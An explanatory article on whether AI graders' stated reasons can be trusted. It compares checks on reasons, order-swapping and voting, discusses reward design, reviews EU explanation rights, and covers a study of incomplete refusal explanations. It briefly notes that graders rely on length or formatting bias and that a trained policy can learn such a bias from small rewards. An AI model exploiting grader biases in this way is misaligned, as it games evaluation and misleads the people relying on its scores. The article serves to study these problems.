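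Getting reasons from people takes longer. Feng and colleagues timed 20 graduate-level researchers as they compared pairs of answers. The researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from different models, and 10.4 minutes when they came from the same model and the differences were subtler. At that speed, people would need between 71 and 102 hours to judge the 587 failed verdicts in the illustration again. On complex tasks, people's own choices were inconsistent for about a third of pairs, so a person's verdict doesn't always settle the matter either.

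Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that the human critiques in HelpSteer3 may not transfer to people with different preferences, for example in another region or culture. A developer grading for such users might have to pay for new critiques.

### Could something simpler work as well?

A developer can swap the order of the two answers and run the grader once more, without a checker or a reference. Feng and colleagues tried this on 1,120 pairs. The two verdicts conflicted on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

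To compare this with the check on reasons, suppose the grader in the illustration is right 75.5% of the time averaged over both orders, never declares a tie, and changes its choice on 250 of the 1,000 pairs when the order is swapped. It is right once and wrong once on each of those 250, so its accuracy there is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. To reach the overall average, it must be right on 84% of the other 750.

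Another option is to have several graders vote. If three graders are each right 75.5% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 85% of the time. All three agree on 445 of every 1,000 pairs, and they are right on 97% of those.

| Method | Verdicts kept | Correct | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check on reasons | 413 | 97% | Reference reasons and a faultless checker |
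| Check that is wrong 25% of the time | 457 | 85% | A checker |
| Drop verdicts that change with the order | 750 | 84% | One more run |
| Majority of three graders | 1,000 | 85% | Two more graders |
| Unanimous verdict of three graders | 445 | 97% | Two more graders |

On these assumptions, swapping the order gives almost the same accuracy as a check without reference reasons and keeps many more verdicts. The figures for voting are too optimistic, because real graders share many of their mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that panels of graders improved results by at most 15%. Running the same grader three times would probably help less than asking three different ones.

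Voting, like swapping, misses a preference for length if all the graders share it. A check on reasons might detect it, since graders that rely on length or formatting sometimes say so, and the methods therefore work better together. Swapping first would remove the least informative verdicts with little effort. The developer could then have the checker or a person review the verdicts with the most serious consequences.

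### Which choice suits which use?

In a benchmark, there is little reason to discard verdicts whose reasons fail. The labels already show which verdicts are right, and a benchmark that gave these verdicts no credit would report the fidelity score as accuracy. The reported accuracy of the grader in the illustration would be 40.1% instead of 75.5%. Publishing both numbers gives readers more information and takes no more work than publishing only the lower one.

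When a developer trains a grader, discarding or down-weighting a verdict means deciding how much to reward it, and gates and bonuses set that reward differently. Reruns take almost no extra computation, because the training algorithm already samples several judgments of each pair, and one of them may reach the right verdict for good reasons.

When a grader trains another model, the developer has to distinguish between discarding a verdict and giving it a reward of zero. On Lai and colleagues' scale, where a win earns +1 and a loss −1, replacing a failed verdict with 0 treats the comparison as a tie. But if a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the same replacement turns every win with bad reasons into a loss, which penalizes the policy for the grader's poor explanation. Leaving the comparison out of the calculation avoids this.

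Lower weights are also easy to apply in this setting, since a program can simply multiply a reward by 0.2. But they don't remove a bias, because the policy can still learn it from many small rewards. A developer who keeps finding the same bad reason should fix the grader instead of discounting its verdicts one at a time.

### What do people need from the reasons?

When a machine fails a student or rejects an applicant, that person needs reasons even if the result is correct. They need them to decide whether to challenge the result and what to change before trying again.

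European law already recognizes part of this. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her automatically. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

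The result the agency reported to CK also differed from the one its assessment had produced. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that her right to information covers this discrepancy too, so the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. This comes close to requiring faithfulness. A sensible account of some other procedure wouldn't be enough, and perhaps neither would a grader's rationale if nobody had tested whether it matched the real grounds.

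The Court based this right on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The EU's AI Act adds another right for people significantly affected by a decision based on a "high-risk" AI system. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) requires whoever uses the system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include evaluating school exams, CVs and loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

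It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union postponed many of the rules for these high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, but not Article 86. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments left other obligations' dates unchanged, so the article seems to be formally in force. But the EU also postponed the rule that defines which systems count as high-risk, and a company could argue that no system qualifies until that rule applies.

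The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim. Proposed changes to that law were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

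### Can a true reason still be useless?

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied language models that explain why a set of fixed rules denied someone's request. In one example, a family applied for public housing in the United States. Its assets were over the $100,000 limit, and it also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal, but the model mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the home would still disqualify it.

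The model's explanation was true, justified the refusal, and named a rule that had applied, so it would pass a check for soundness, support or faithfulness. Arunkumar therefore proposes also testing whether changing only the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. If several independent reasons each justify a refusal, an explanation passes only if it cites something from each of them.

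Arunkumar applied the test to seven sets of rules for computer access and US benefits. In six of them, when a refusal had several reasons, citing just one was almost never enough. In the seventh, all the reasons depended on one fact, so changing that fact removed them all.

Asking whether the reasons were correct didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave 84% of a sample of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings ranked a useful explanation above a useless one only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Asking whether acting on the explanation would work raised the figure to 97%. A checker's instructions can therefore matter as much as its ability, and a check designed to protect training data may do little for an applicant.

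Telling the models to name every rule that caused the refusal also helped, raising the share of useful explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had passed the test less than 90% of the time. The strongest models needed this less, but even they averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Specific advice was worse. When three small models were asked to state exactly what the person should change, their advice worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

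An essay grader can make the same mistake. Suppose an essay fails both because it has no sources and because it answers the wrong question. A rationale that mentions only the sources may support the fail, but a student who adds only sources will fail again. Essay marks seldom follow rules as exact as those Arunkumar used, so nobody can calculate which changes would reverse them. The university can still test the advice by making the suggested changes to a copy of the essay and running the grader on it.

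In the three sets of benefit rules, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons would have stood whatever the applicant changed, because they depended on facts such as citizenship. These shares count possible combinations of facts, not real applicants. For these refusals, the most useful explanation is that applying again won't help.

If an AI grader's reasons for a student's mark fail a check, the right response depends partly on whether the mark is a pass or a fail. A pass can stand while someone looks for better reasons, since cancelling it would harm the student and might prove unnecessary. A fail needs more caution, because the student could lose a place or a grant before anyone finds better reasons. The university could suspend those consequences and have a person mark the essay without seeing the grader's mark or reasons. If that person confirms the fail, the student should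 receive that person's reasons, not the grader's old explanation, which played no part in the new decision.
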